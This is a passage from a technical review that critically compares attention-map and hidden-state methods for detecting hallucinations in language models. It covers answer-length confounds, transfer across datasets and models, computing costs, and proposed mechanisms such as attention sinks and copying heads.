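The best hidden-state probe beats LapEigvals on all three datasets of wrong answers, by 0.025 to 0.045. The comparison somewhat favours the hidden-state probes, because the team tuned their regularisation (how strongly training penalises large coefficients) and which token they read. For LapEigvals, it left the regularisation at its standard setting and tried no more than 20 eigenvalues per head. These disadvantages might explain the smallest gap, but they hardly support the conclusion that LapEigvals is better than a well-tuned hidden-state probe at finding wrong answers.

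For unsupported words, the ranking is less clear, since the best hidden-state probe beats Lookback Lens on NQ but loses to it on CNN. Tuning also mattered here, as adjusting the regularisation of Lookback Lens raised its AUROC on CNN from 0.719 to 0.744, a larger gain than most of the differences between methods in the SinkProbe comparison. The scores also come from a stricter test than the original. Chuang and colleagues split their data at random, so passages from one response could appear in both the training and test data, whereas the CHARM experiments keep each response entirely in one set or the other.

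A small experiment by Mitsuzawa and Garreau (2025), in *MMD-Flagger*, is more favourable to LapEigvals. Their detector, which needs no labels, generates five answers at each of ten temperatures and tracks how far the features of these answers lie from those of the original answer. They tested it with Laplacian eigenvalues, raw attention weights, hidden states and word embeddings as features. The eigenvalues were the best single input on two of three models, with AUROCs of 0.622 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.742 on Gemma-3-4B, compared with 0.555 and 0.500 for the best hidden-state results. But the Gemma result falls to 0.558 with 100 eigenvalues per head instead of ten, and to 0.471 with a different distance measure. Because the results vary so much with these choices, the experiment is weak evidence about which input is more informative.

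### What the edges and the activations add

Adding activations to CHARM's attention features lowers the AUROC by 0.026 on NQ and 0.045 on CNN, raises it by 0.074 on WinoBias and 0.043 on Math, and makes almost no difference on Movies. The losses point to overfitting, as the paper also suggests, because an ideal classifier would ignore an unhelpful input. Even so, the pattern fits the distinction between groundedness and correctness. Attention seems to contain most of what the detector can use when the source is in the prompt, but activations often contain additional information when the detector has to judge whether an answer is right.

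To measure what the graph contributes, the team removed all the edges and trained an ordinary network on the tokens' own lists. The AUROC fell from 0.754 to 0.708 on CNN, but only from 0.817 to 0.806 on Math. These comparisons use the best version of CHARM for each dataset, which for Math is the one that uses activations from the last layer.

The substantial fall on CNN has two possible causes. Removing the edges stops the messages between tokens, and it also deletes every attention weight between different tokens, leaving only the self-attention weights. Lookback Lens has access to the deleted weights but passes no messages, and once tuned it reaches 0.744, close to CHARM's 0.754. On CNN, then, knowing how attention divides between source and response adds more than three points to the score of the network without edges, and CHARM's more elaborate use of the graph adds about one more. On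 NQ, CHARM's lead over Lookback Lens is larger, at 0.029.

The diagonal sometimes does surprisingly well on its own. The method in the fourth row of the table above averages each token's self-attention weights with those of the tokens it attends to, and passes the result to a logistic regression. On Movies, it reaches 0.786, better than any of the hidden-state probes and less than two points below CHARM. The graph determines which tokens enter the average, but all the values come from the diagonal, as with the curvature features and much of CodeTD. On WinoBias the same method reaches only 0.638, so the diagonal is not a general substitute.

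CHARM also needs very few edges. On NQ, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.5 reduces the average number of edges from about 14,900 to 1,100. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive than AUROC to false alarms when hallucinated tokens are rare, falls only from 0.403 to 0.384. That is still above the best hidden-state probe, at 0.362. Each row of an attention map sums to 1, so at a threshold of 0.5 a token keeps at most one edge per head. Most of the useful information on this dataset must therefore lie in the strongest edges. The largest weight in each row, which nearly determines MTop-Div, would plausibly be a strong baseline too.

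### Answer length and other shallow cues

All these comparisons assume that the features detect something about hallucination rather than a side effect of it, such as length. Wrong answers may be longer because the model rambles when it has no clear answer, and a longer answer is also more likely to contain a mistake. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that simple rules based only on response length can rival complex detectors.

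Length can also distort a comparison between features, since some depend on it more than others. With evenly spread attention, the lookback ratio is 0.5 at any length. Sink scores vary with length, although Binkowski and colleagues describe their sink-score features as independent of it. Only the number of features is independent of length. If attention were spread evenly, the highest sink score would be about 0.052 in a text of 100 tokens and 0.0075 in one of 1,000. Scores from heads with a dominant sink depend on length much less. But a probe with access to every head can use the heads whose scores vary most with length, so SinkProbe's small lead over the lookback ratio could come from length alone.

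Tokens near the end of the text give the probe another cue because their sink scores average few attention weights. The last token's score is just its self-attention weight, and the score of the token before it averages only two weights. Such scores vary more than those of earlier tokens and reach the top of the list more easily, which may partly explain why the paper finds that lower-ranked sinks often come from the answer. The most common top sinks are opening markers, spaces, punctuation and markers of answer format, so the probe may respond to how an answer is laid out and how it ends.

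AttentionScore shows signs of the same problem. In Binkowski and colleagues' LapEigvals experiments, its AUROC was 0.511 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.1. In the SinkProbe experiments, it reached 0.678 with the same model, dataset and temperature but a different prompt and judge. In the CHARM experiments, all with Mistral-7B, it scored about 0.65 on Math and 0.39 to 0.42 on WinoBias, where answers without hallucinations tended to get higher scores. This reversal between datasets could occur if AttentionScore measures length rather than hallucination, and wrong answers are longer in some datasets and shorter in others. None of the papers checks whether answer lengths differ in this way.

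The CHARM paper tests whether detectors still work on texts longer than those they were trained on. The detectors were trained on the shorter texts in CNN, up to about 1,200 tokens, and tested on the longest fifth, which run to about 2,700. CHARM scored 0.745, Lookback Lens 0.739 and the best hidden-state probe 0.716, all close to their results on the ordinary division of the data, so the detectors still work on longer texts. The test doesn't show whether they use length as a cue, and most of the length in these texts comes from the article, not the summary.

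An easy way to check for the effect of length would be to train a classifier on the number of answer tokens alone, as Voronkova and colleagues did for code, or to compare wrong and right answers of equal length. The SinkProbe, TOHA and CHARM experiments include neither check. Length is the greatest concern where a detector scores whole answers and short answers are more often labelled correct, as on CoQA. It is less of a concern for NQ and CNN, where the detectors score individual tokens, because length can't distinguish tokens within the same response. A token's position could still help a detector if models tend to drift away from the source towards the end of a response.

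## Transfer to other datasets and models

In most experiments so far, researchers fitted and tested each detector on a single dataset and model. In practice, people rarely have labelled answers from the exact setting they care about. They may have a detector fitted on quiz questions and want to check summaries, or have one fitted on a model they have since replaced.

Several methods use no labels and already score between 0.65 and 0.75, so there is no reason to use a transferred detector unless it beats them, and not just chance, on the new data. Comparing it with a detector fitted on the new data also shows how much performance is lost in the transfer.

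If every detector score rises by 0.2 on a new dataset, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold chosen on the old dataset now flags far too many answers. The main transfer studies report only AUROC, so they don't show whether a threshold carries over. Good transfer also doesn't prove that a detector relies on a fundamental sign of ungrounded generation. If wrong answers are longer in both datasets, a detector that measures length will transfer well.

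### LapEigvals on other question sets

Binkowski and colleagues trained LapEigvals on each of their six question sets and tested it on all six, using answers from Llama-3.1-8B. In the table, rows are training sets and columns are test sets.

| Trained on | CoQA | HaluEval | NQ-Open | SQuADv2 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.830 | 0.790 | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.629 |
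| HaluEval | 0.685 | 0.873 | 0.796 | 0.778 | 0.848 | 0.595 |
| NQ-Open | 0.656 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.748 | 0.843 | 0.564 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.673 | 0.801 | 0.806 | 0.791 | 0.841 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA | 0.702 | 0.813 | 0.818 | 0.773 | 0.889 | 0.522 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.590 | 0.552 | 0.529 | 0.569 | 0.631 | 0.829 |

When a probe trained on one of HaluEval, NQ-Open, SQuADv2 and TriviaQA is tested on another, its score drops by only about 0.04 on average. This is encouraging, but all four datasets consist of general factual questions, and the model, the judge and the prompt with its five worked examples stay the same throughout. The team trained a new probe for each of the other prompts it tried, so the experiments don't show whether a probe still works when the prompt changes.

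LapEigvals, the probe on log-determinants and the probe on self-attention weights each lose about 0.13 on average over all 30 moves. The next table shows how they differ despite these similar averages.

| | Log-determinants | Self-attention weights | LapEigvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on the same set | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Moved among the five sets other than TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
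| Moved to TruthfulQA | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Moved from TruthfulQA | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

LapEigvals transfers best among the five ordinary datasets and worst to and from TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA has only about 150 test answers, so a detector that guesses at random could easily score anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60 on it. Most of LapEigvals' transferred scores on TruthfulQA are therefore hard to distinguish from guessing.

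Binkowski and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA's small size or its imbalance between right and wrong answers may be responsible. Size could explain why a probe trained on TruthfulQA's roughly 600 answers does badly elsewhere, but not why a probe trained on thousands of TriviaQA answers does badly on TruthfulQA. A more likely reason is that TruthfulQA involves a different kind of error. Its questions are about popular misconceptions, and a model may recall a popular myth as firmly as a fact. A probe that detects shaky recall would then miss these errors. If so, the 0.829 that LapEigvals reaches when trained on TruthfulQA must come from something else, perhaps from detecting which questions invite a myth.

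### TOHA with heads chosen on another dataset

TOHA uses labels only to choose attention heads, so it has less to transfer than a trained probe. Bazarova and colleagues chose heads for Mistral-7B on each of their five datasets and tested each choice on all five. They report that when the test set is CNN/DM or XSum, heads chosen on another dataset do about as well as heads chosen on the test dataset itself. They found no significant differences in t-tests, with p-values from 0.27 to 0.52 on CNN/DM and from 0.13 to 1.00 on XSum.

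The test on CNN/DM could not have detected a serious loss, so its non-significant result is not reassuring. A t-test compares the gap between two averages with the variation between runs. With five runs on each side, the gap must exceed about 2.3 standard errors to be significant. TOHA's score on CNN/DM is 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.09. If the transferred scores vary as much, the standard error of the gap is 0.09 × √(2/5), or about 0.057, and the gap must exceed 0.13. If the transferred heads were no better than chance and averaged 0.50, the gap would be only 0.10 and the p-value about 0.12, so the paper could still have reported no significant loss.

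XSum allows a somewhat better test. The standard deviation there is 0.05, so a drop from 0.66 to 0.50 would be clear, but a drop of 0.06 would not. If both versions of TOHA used the same five splits, comparing them split by split would have been more sensitive, because a difficult split lowers both scores.

These are also the two datasets on which TOHA does worst, so its scores had little room to fall. On MS MARCO, CoQA and SQuAD, where TOHA scores higher, the paper gives no p-values and reports only that transferred heads remain competitive with other methods.

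The consistency of the heads is better evidence of transfer. On all three datasets compared, the same four heads in Mistral-7B and the same three in Llama-2-7B had clearly higher MTop-Div for hallucinated answers. But the best heads on MS MARCO by entropy, largest singular value or distance between barcodes did not carry over to CoQA.

Bazarova and colleagues also tried TOHA without labelled answers. They averaged MTop-Div over the model's four strongest copying heads. Finding these heads doesn't require knowing which answers are hallucinated.

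| Heads used | Llama-2-7B, CoQA | Llama-2-7B, MS MARCO | Mistral-7B, CoQA | Mistral-7B, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen with 100 labelled answers | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Four strongest copying heads | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Labels add almost nothing for Llama-2-7B but at least 0.10 for Mistral-7B. Even for Mistral-7B, the label-free version scores above most rival methods on MS MARCO, so its score is a useful minimum that heads chosen on another dataset should match.

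### CodeTD on another set of exercises

CodeTD transfers less well between HumanEval and MBPP than one might expect from their similarity. Both consist of short Python exercises, but when Voronkova and colleagues trained the detector on one and tested it on the other, AUROC ranged from about 0.57 to 0.80, depending on the model and the direction. When they trained and tested it on the same dataset, the average AUROC was above 0.81 for each dataset. The average log-probability of the program's tokens, which requires no training, sometimes did better than the transferred detector.

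Some of CodeTD's best features depend only on the problem description, which may explain part of the performance lost in transfer. The exercises in HumanEval and MBPP are worded differently, so a classifier that has learned to recognize hard HumanEval descriptions may make mistakes on MBPP ones.

### Why maps from different models don't line up

Moving a detector to another model is harder because the number of input features changes. With 100 eigenvalues per head, LapEigvals produces 102,400 features for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and 67,200 for Llama-3.2-3B, which has 672. A probe trained on one model's features therefore can't take the other's as input, which Binkowski and colleagues list as a limitation.

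Head 5 in one model has no particular counterpart in another, even if both models have the same number of layers and heads, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping heads 5 and 12, along with their matrices, would leave a model's outputs unchanged. TOHA has the same difficulty. The heads it selects are specific to a model, so each new model needs its own labelled answers unless one settles for reusing the heads selected for another model.

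Hidden-state detectors also transfer poorly between models. Deng and colleagues took three models of about 8 billion parameters whose activation vectors have the same length, trained three kinds of hidden-state detector on each, and tested them on the other two. All three kinds of detector worked well on the model they were trained on but performed close to chance on the others.

Chuang and colleagues moved Lookback Lens from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to the 13-billion-parameter version without retraining the detector. They fitted a linear regression that estimates the smaller model's 1,024 lookback ratios from the larger model's 1,600. Fitting the regression requires running both models on the same texts, but no additional labelled answers.

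Another remedy is to use features that don't depend on individual heads. HalluZig averages the heads of each layer and summarises the result in a fixed number of values, so its classifier accepts input from any model. Samaga and colleagues trained it on attention maps from Llama-3-8B and tested it on maps from Vicuna-7B, where it beat an untrained score by 3 points. It won by 7 in the reverse direction. The two models appear together only in the FAVA experiments, where neither wrote the passages, so this test probably changed the model processing the text but not the kind of text. If the test set was the usual one of about 92 passages, the sampling error on a single AUROC is about 10 points either way, so neither lead is firm evidence.

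### CHORD

Deng and colleagues designed CHORD specifically to work on models it was not trained on. It builds its graphs from hidden states, so its results are not evidence about attention maps, but they show what a purpose-built method can achieve. It works as follows:

1. Stretch every activation vector to a common length by spacing its numbers evenly and filling the gaps with zeros. Stretched to length six, the vector (a, b, c) becomes (a, 0, b, 0, c, 0).
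2. Select a fixed number of layers and answer tokens, and cut each stretched vector into equal blocks. Every block becomes a node.
3. Connect every pair of nodes. The edge between two nodes records how far apart they are in layer, token and block position, and how similar their contents are.
4. Pass information along the edges with a small attention network, combine the nodes into one vector, and turn that vector into a probability.
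5. During training, repeatedly set aside one of the training models as if it were new, and favour changes to the detector that also help on that model.

The experiments used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For each test, the team trained CHORD on two families and tested it on the third. The strongest untrained competing method was InterrogateLLM, which prompts a model to reconstruct the question from the answer and measures how close the reconstruction is to the original. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the eight models.

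| Task | InterrogateLLM | CHORD |
|---|---|---|
| Questions (four sets) | 0.710 | 0.802 |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 0.730 | 0.830 |
| Programs (MBPP) | 0.694 | 0.734 |
| Calls to software tools (xLAM) | 0.742 | 0.856 |
| All seven sets | 0.715 | 0.804 |

CHORD came first in all 56 combinations of model and dataset. Removing either of its main components lowers its average to roughly that of InterrogateLLM. The average is 0.708 without the attention network in step 4 and 0.727 without the training procedure in step 5.

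The adapted version of LapEigvals averaged 0.50, the same as guessing. The adaptation changed the features so much that this result may be weak evidence about the original, but a further experiment suggests that the change of model is mainly responsible for the low score. When Deng and colleagues kept the model fixed, trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh, the ordinary trained detectors, including the adapted LapEigvals, rose to between 0.64 and 0.68. The features therefore contain some information within a model that is lost between models. These detectors still scored below InterrogateLLM, at 0.715, and CHORD, at 0.780. No experiment changed the model and the dataset at the same time, so the results don't show how well the detectors would work for a user with a new model and a new task.

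It is less clear what CHORD has learned. Questions that are hard for Llama are usually hard for Qwen too, so a detector could transfer between models by recognising difficult questions. The team kept each question in either the training or the test data, so CHORD could not rely on memorising particular questions, but it could still learn which kinds models tend to get wrong. The labels also count an answer as sound when the model admits it doesn't know. Models decline to answer in similar words, so a detector that recognises those words would score better on every model.

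The paper's explanation is that relations between tokens, layers and blocks are more stable across models than the activations themselves. In a preliminary experiment meant to show this, a probe on a plain average of selected activation vectors scored 0.47 to 0.52 on a new model. A probe on a weighted average, which gives more weight to vectors that differ more from the others, scored 0.62 to 0.67. But a weighted average of activation vectors has the same coordinates as the vectors. If the 500th coordinate means one thing in Llama and another in Qwen, reweighting the tokens doesn't change that. The improvement is therefore puzzling, and it doesn't establish that the relations explain the transfer.

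The comparison also omits a simpler solution, which is to have a single open model read the answers of all eight models. An ordinary probe on that model's activations or attention maps would avoid the mismatch. Samaga and colleagues did this with RAGTruth responses without losing performance, and Voronkova and colleagues also had one code model read another's programs. Such a detector depends on what is visible in the text, but CHORD may too. It also needs only the prompt and the answer, not the hidden states that CHORD requires from the model that wrote the answer.

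### Access to attention maps

This matters most for closed models, whose providers don't release attention maps or hidden states, so outsiders can only use a reader. Deng and colleagues rightly argue that the restriction is less serious for a company that monitors a model on its own servers, but the company still has to compute the maps.

A model with 1,024 heads produces about a gigabyte of attention weights for a text of 1,000 tokens, at two bytes per weight. This size grows with the square of the text's length. The longest sources in Chen and colleagues' benchmark have 94,000 characters, or roughly 23,500 tokens, so their attention weights would take up more than 500 gigabytes.

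FlashAttention avoids this storage. For each token it keeps only the largest dot product so far, a running total for the softmax and a partial output, and it discards each block of earlier tokens once it has used it. How hard a feature is to compute then depends on which weights it needs:

- A self-attention weight needs only one dot product and the final softmax total, so AttentionScore and the other diagonal features cost very little.
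- The lookback ratio needs one more running total, for the prompt tokens.
- The largest weight in each row, which nearly determines MTop-Div, follows from the largest dot product, with a small change to leave out the diagonal.
- Sink scores and LapEigvals need column totals. A weight can't enter a column total until its own row is complete, so these features require a second pass.
- Barcodes need the individual weights.

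TOHA needs less attention data than the other barcode methods because it ignores links within the prompt and uses at most ten heads. It needs only the rows of the response tokens in those heads, which take up about 66 megabytes for a 140-token summary of the 23,500-token source. HalluZig and CodeTD use every head, and CodeTD also needs the rows of the prompt.

### Model size and design

Most tests of attention features use models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. A few use larger ones, such as the curvature experiments on Qwen3-32B and CodeTD's experiments on a 34-billion-parameter code model. CHORD was also tested on larger models, but its scores come from hidden states. They rise from 0.794 on the 3-billion-parameter Llama to 0.830 on the 70-billion-parameter one, but show almost no trend with size on the Qwen models. Bazarova and colleagues say that TOHA still needs testing on larger and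 proprietary models.

Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning between the source and the final answer, which makes it unclear whether the reasoning should count as part of the prompt or the response. If the model copies a fact from the source into its reasoning and from there into the answer, the answer may attend mostly to the reasoning. Counting the reasoning as part of the response would then give a fully grounded answer a low lookback ratio. But if the reasoning counts as part of the prompt, a detail invented there would look like source material. The curvature features did reasonably well on Qwen3-32B, but they were tested on questions without a source, where this problem doesn't arise.

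Sliding-window attention, in which a token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, would affect most of these features. Once the source is further back than the window, every weight on it is zero, whether or not the answer is faithful. The opening marker also falls outside the window, so it can't serve as a sink. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, one of the models in the TOHA experiments, has a 4,096-token window, but nearly all the test texts are probably shorter than that, so the results are weak evidence about the window's effect.

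Hybrid models replace many of their attention layers with layers that keep a running summary of the text. The replacement layers produce no attention maps, so a detector has fewer heads to use. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the models in the CHORD experiments, has this design. The adapted LapEigvals scored 0.50 on it but scored about the same on the conventional models, so we can't tell from this result whether the hybrid design affects detection.

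Some newer models let a head put part of its weight on nothing, so it doesn't need a token as a sink. The rows of the attention map then add up to less than 1. Outgoingness depends on a token's attention to others being equal to 1 minus its self-attention weight, which is no longer true in these models. This change would also affect SinkProbe and LapEigvals, since both use the attention that tokens receive. There is no obvious reason why a detector fitted on a model with strong sinks would work on a model without them, and none of the detection studies has tested this.

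Bazarova and colleagues tested TOHA only on text. They note that models that take images as well as text would need a new definition of the graph, because some of its nodes would be pieces of an image.

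## Evidence about the mechanism

A detector can work well on new datasets and still reveal little about why models hallucinate. If an obscure question makes a model guess and also makes its attention spread out, a probe can predict the error from the attention, but changing the attention wouldn't prevent the error. The error can also come before the attention pattern, because most of these features cover the whole answer and so include the attention that later words give to an invented detail.

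HalluZig and the detector by Ogasa and Arase also use attention maps from a separate model that reads the text. Those maps can't show what went wrong in the model that generated it.

Researchers argued about whether attention explains a model's output before anyone used it to detect hallucinations. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace showed that they could often change a text classifier's attention weights drastically without changing its prediction much. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the original weights can still be meaningful even if other weights give a similar prediction, and that whether attention explains the output depends on what one expects of an explanation. Both papers studied small recurrent networks. For large language models, a more convincing test is to change what an attention head does and see whether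 the output changes.

### Blocked information flow

The bottleneck hypothesis comes from research on graph neural networks, which pass information along the edges of a graph. Each node stores what it receives in a fixed-size vector, but the number of nodes that can influence it grows quickly with every round of messages. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) describes over-squashing as the resulting compression, which distorts or loses information. A narrow connection between two regions of the graph can make this worse, because all information passing between them has to go through a few nodes.

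Barbero, Banino and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Transformers need glasses!* (2024). They analysed the last token's vector in the final layer, which the model uses to choose the next token. Information from an early token can reach that vector by many routes, stopping at different tokens along the way, while information from a late token has few. With five tokens and three layers, 15 routes lead from the first token to the last, but only one leads from the last token to itself.

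The attention weights determine how much each route carries. If two successive layers both used the weights of the small map from the first section, token 1's share of token 4's result would rise from 0.7 after one layer to 0.88 after two, and token 3's share would fall from 0.1 to 0.03. This calculation ignores everything in the layers except attention. A bottleneck of this kind is a property of the whole stack of layers, so a feature computed from one head's map can't measure it directly.

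Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 a row of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. The model began to answer "one" when the row reached about 300 digits. The task was considerably easier when the zero came first and the model was asked for the first digit. Alternating ones and zeros also helped, as did a hint to check carefully.

Rounding can cause this kind of failure. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over n digits, one of which is 0 and the rest 1, and each digit's value is the digit itself. The head's output is then 1 − 1/n. Many models store numbers with eight significant bits, and at that precision the output rounds to exactly 1 once n exceeds about 512, so no later layer can detect the zero from that output.

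These results show that a model can lose information from its input. But a long row of identical digits is an extreme case. The experiments also test copying and counting, not whether a model invents details in ordinary answers, so linking over-squashing to hallucination requires separate evidence.

Binkowski and colleagues proposed the bottleneck hypothesis when they introduced LapEigvals, but their test couldn't confirm it. They used a two-sided test, which detects a difference in either direction between the eigenvalues of hallucinated and sound answers, whereas the hypothesis predicts a particular direction. The eigenvalues also don't measure bottlenecks, so a significant difference in 91% of heads is compatible with more blockage, less blockage or no change. Jalilifard and colleagues similarly object that the LapEigvals experiments don't show how the eigenvalues vary between hallucinated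 and sound answers.

Their own study does report the directions in which hallucinated answers differed from sound ones, shown in the table. They computed each head's average curvature in the last five layers while four models answered NQ-Open questions, and compared entropy, outgoingness and self-attention across all layers.

| Model | Curvature | Entropy and outgoingness | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
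| Llama-3.1-8B | lower in most heads | higher | lower in most heads |
| Mistral 7B | lower in most heads | higher | lower in most heads |
| Phi-4 | lower mainly in the last layer | little difference | higher in most heads |
| Qwen3-32B | lower mainly in the last layer | little difference | higher in most heads |

Hallucinated answers are associated with more diffuse attention in Llama and Mistral, and with tokens that attend more to themselves in Phi-4 and Qwen. Jalilifard and colleagues interpret both patterns as impaired context sharing, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a difference in either direction counts as support. Their interpretation of the Llama and Mistral results also conflicts with their own definition of outgoingness, in which high values mean broader context sharing.

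The curvature results don't fit the theory well either. In Llama and Mistral, hallucinated answers have higher entropy and higher outgoingness. According to the reasoning behind the entropy feature, both should accompany higher curvature, but the hallucinated answers have lower curvature.

Answer length could explain these differences. If attention were spread evenly, a longer text would have lower self-attention, higher outgoingness, higher entropy and much lower curvature. Curvature would fall because the penalty adds a term for every other edge leaving the two tokens. The formula gives an average curvature of roughly −90 for a text of 100 tokens and −930 for one of 1,000. Longer hallucinated answers would therefore produce every difference in the Llama and Mistral rows, but the paper doesn't report answer lengths. Length explains the Phi-4 and Qwen results less easily. Shorter hallucinated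 answers would raise self-attention in those models, but they would also raise curvature, and the measured curvature in the last layer is lower for hallucinated answers.

Jalilifard and colleagues illustrate the supposed failure with a token that gathers context from earlier tokens, followed by a token that attends mostly to itself and so loses that context. In a real model, each layer adds its heads' outputs to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it. Strong self-attention in one head therefore does not erase what the vector already holds, and another head in the same layer may still collect the context.

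They conclude that hallucination can be interpreted as a failure to integrate information from the prompt. But their prompts contained questions without source passages, so there was no answer to integrate. They acknowledge that their features can't distinguish impaired context sharing from a gap in the model's knowledge, which is the more obvious explanation for a wrong answer to a quiz question.

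### Attention sinks

A sink with a short value vector, which the opening marker tends to have, changes a head's output very little. If the value vector is long, the head adds nearly the same large vector to every token that attends strongly to the sink. Binkowski and colleagues call such a sink computationally active, and they explain SinkProbe's success by saying that hallucinations are associated with active sinks.

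They support this with two measurements. First, they trained a version of the probe that could keep only a few inputs and added up the absolute sizes of its coefficients in each layer. The middle and final layers had the largest totals. Second, they compared the lengths of the attention output vectors in hallucinated and sound answers, using the tokens that mattered most to the probe. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and NQ-Open, the middle layers had both the largest differences in length and the largest coefficients. The two measures diverged in some other layers.

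The match in the middle layers is suggestive, but it comes from one model and two datasets. It also concerns the output of a layer's attention, not the value vectors of the sinks. The output's length depends on the directions of the value vectors as well as their lengths. Two value vectors of length 1, each with weight 0.5, give an output of length 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they point in opposite directions. A longer output could therefore come from better-aligned value vectors rather than longer ones.

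The opening marker can attend only to itself, so its value vector is the same in every answer from a given model. The difference in value length must therefore come from other tokens. This fits the finding that SinkProbe improves noticeably when it uses two to five sinks per head instead of only the strongest.

The layer totals add up absolute coefficients, so they also don't show whether hallucinated answers have stronger or weaker sinks. A positive coefficient means that a stronger sink makes a hallucination more likely, and a negative one means the opposite, but taking absolute values removes the sign.

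The paper gives two accounts that are hard to reconcile. The first is that hallucination reflects a shift from attention spread over the input to compressed computation that relies on what the model learned in training. The second is that excessive mixing of information in the middle and final layers may drive the signal. Binkowski and colleagues cite work suggesting that attention sinks exist to prevent excessive mixing, so stronger sinks should support the first account and count against the second. Layers might differ in their behavior, but showing this would require the signs of the coefficients.

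When Ogasa and Arase scaled attention weights by vector length, their detector's scores barely changed. This is some evidence that value vectors are not important, at least for detection. Binkowski and colleagues describe sink scores as a correlational signal. They propose testing causation by removing heads, or by discouraging sinks with large outputs during training, and then checking whether the model hallucinates less.

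### Copying heads

Bazarova and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for TOHA by connecting the heads it selects to token copying, a known function of attention heads. They ranked every head in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B by how strongly it copies tokens, then checked the ranks of the heads that TOHA had chosen in at least 20% of runs. These heads were often in their model's top 25. Each model has 1,024 heads, so only about 2% of randomly chosen heads would rank that high.

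In the same study, hallucinated answers often attended strongly to the first token in these heads, while grounded answers did so less. Copying heads are known to attend to the first token by default when they find no earlier occurrence of the current pattern. An invented detail has no match in the source, so the head would have nothing to copy.

This explanation seems to conflict with how TOHA selects heads. The first token belongs to the prompt, so strong attention to it shortens the distance between response and prompt, which should lower MTop-Div. But TOHA selects heads in which MTop-Div is higher for hallucinated answers. Bazarova and colleagues don't address this conflict.

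Both observations can be true if the default attention to the first token is weaker than the attention to a successful match. Suppose a grounded token places 0.9 of its attention on the source word it is copying and 0.05 on the first token. Its distance from the prompt is 0.1. A hallucinated token has no match, so it places 0.6 on the first token and spreads the rest thinly, which makes its distance 0.4. Its attention to the first token is twelve times higher, but it is still farther from the prompt than the grounded token. If it placed 0.95 on the first token instead, its distance would be 0.05, and it would look better grounded than the copied token.

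The paper illustrates the pattern with one hallucinated and one grounded answer and gives no typical weights, so it isn't clear how often this condition holds. Leaving the first token out of the graph would be a simple check. In the example, the hallucinated token's distance would rise to at least 0.6, unless a later token had a strong link to it, while the grounded token's would stay at 0.1. If the explanation is correct, TOHA should then detect more hallucinations.

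Attention to the first token can't be the full explanation, because a classifier trained on it did far worse than one trained on MTop-Div. If copying heads reliably shifted their attention to the first token in hallucinated answers, measuring that attention directly should work better.

The label-free version of TOHA is a stronger test of the copying explanation, because it chooses heads only by how strongly they copy. The table compares it with three other methods that need no labels. SelfCheckGPT uses one extra answer here, semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across several answers, and the method in the last row uses the model's uncertainty about its next token.

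| Method | Llama-2-7B, CoQA | Llama-2-7B, MS MARCO | Mistral-7B, CoQA | Mistral-7B, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four strongest copying heads | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Next-token uncertainty | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The copying heads' 0.89 for Llama-2-7B on CoQA is impressive, but they rank first in only one of the four columns. On MS MARCO, which has human labels, they do slightly worse than next-token uncertainty with both models. The CoQA labels also favour a detector of copying, since they count an answer as grounded only if it exactly matches a reference. A copying head may detect that the model copied something without detecting whether the answer has support.

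The comparison also lacks a control. Bazarova and colleagues don't report results for four random heads, or for four heads with a different known function, so we can't tell how much of the 0.89 depends on copying.

### Unstable loops

Samaga and colleagues propose that loops in the attention graph correspond to the model's reasoning. They interpret a loop that lasts through many layers as a concept the model has consolidated, and many short-lived loops as "spurious thought loops" that lead to a hallucination.

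The shortest loops should be the clearest sign of the proposed failure, but HalluZig can't test this because it removes loops that last fewer than five layers from the classifier's input.

The evidence from individual answers is also thin. Samaga and colleagues plot the barcodes of three hallucinated and three sound passages from FAVA as points and observe that the two groups look different. They don't report whether hallucinated passages have more short-lived loops on average, and they don't compare passages of equal length. The three models in this experiment also didn't write the passages, so even a clear difference wouldn't show that flawed reasoning in a model had produced the errors.

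Calling these loops circular reasoning is also misleading, because information can't travel around them. Averaging a layer's attention heads can create loops that no single head contains. If one head links tokens 1 and 2, another links 2 and 3, and a third links 1 and 3, the averaged graph has a triangle, although the heads may be doing unrelated things.

### Interventions

None of the studies above changes a model's attention and measures whether it hallucinates more or less. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) come closer in *ReDeEP*, with an experiment on Llama-2-7B and the RAGTruth training set. They wanted to separate a model's use of the supplied text from its use of knowledge stored in training. They locate that knowledge mainly in the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately after the attention heads have moved information between tokens.

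They first measured use of the source and use of stored knowledge. For the source, they took the 10% of source tokens that a head attends to most, averaged those tokens' final vectors, and calculated how similar the average was to the vector of the token being processed. For stored knowledge, they converted a token's vector into next-word predictions before and after each feed-forward layer, and calculated how much the predictions changed.

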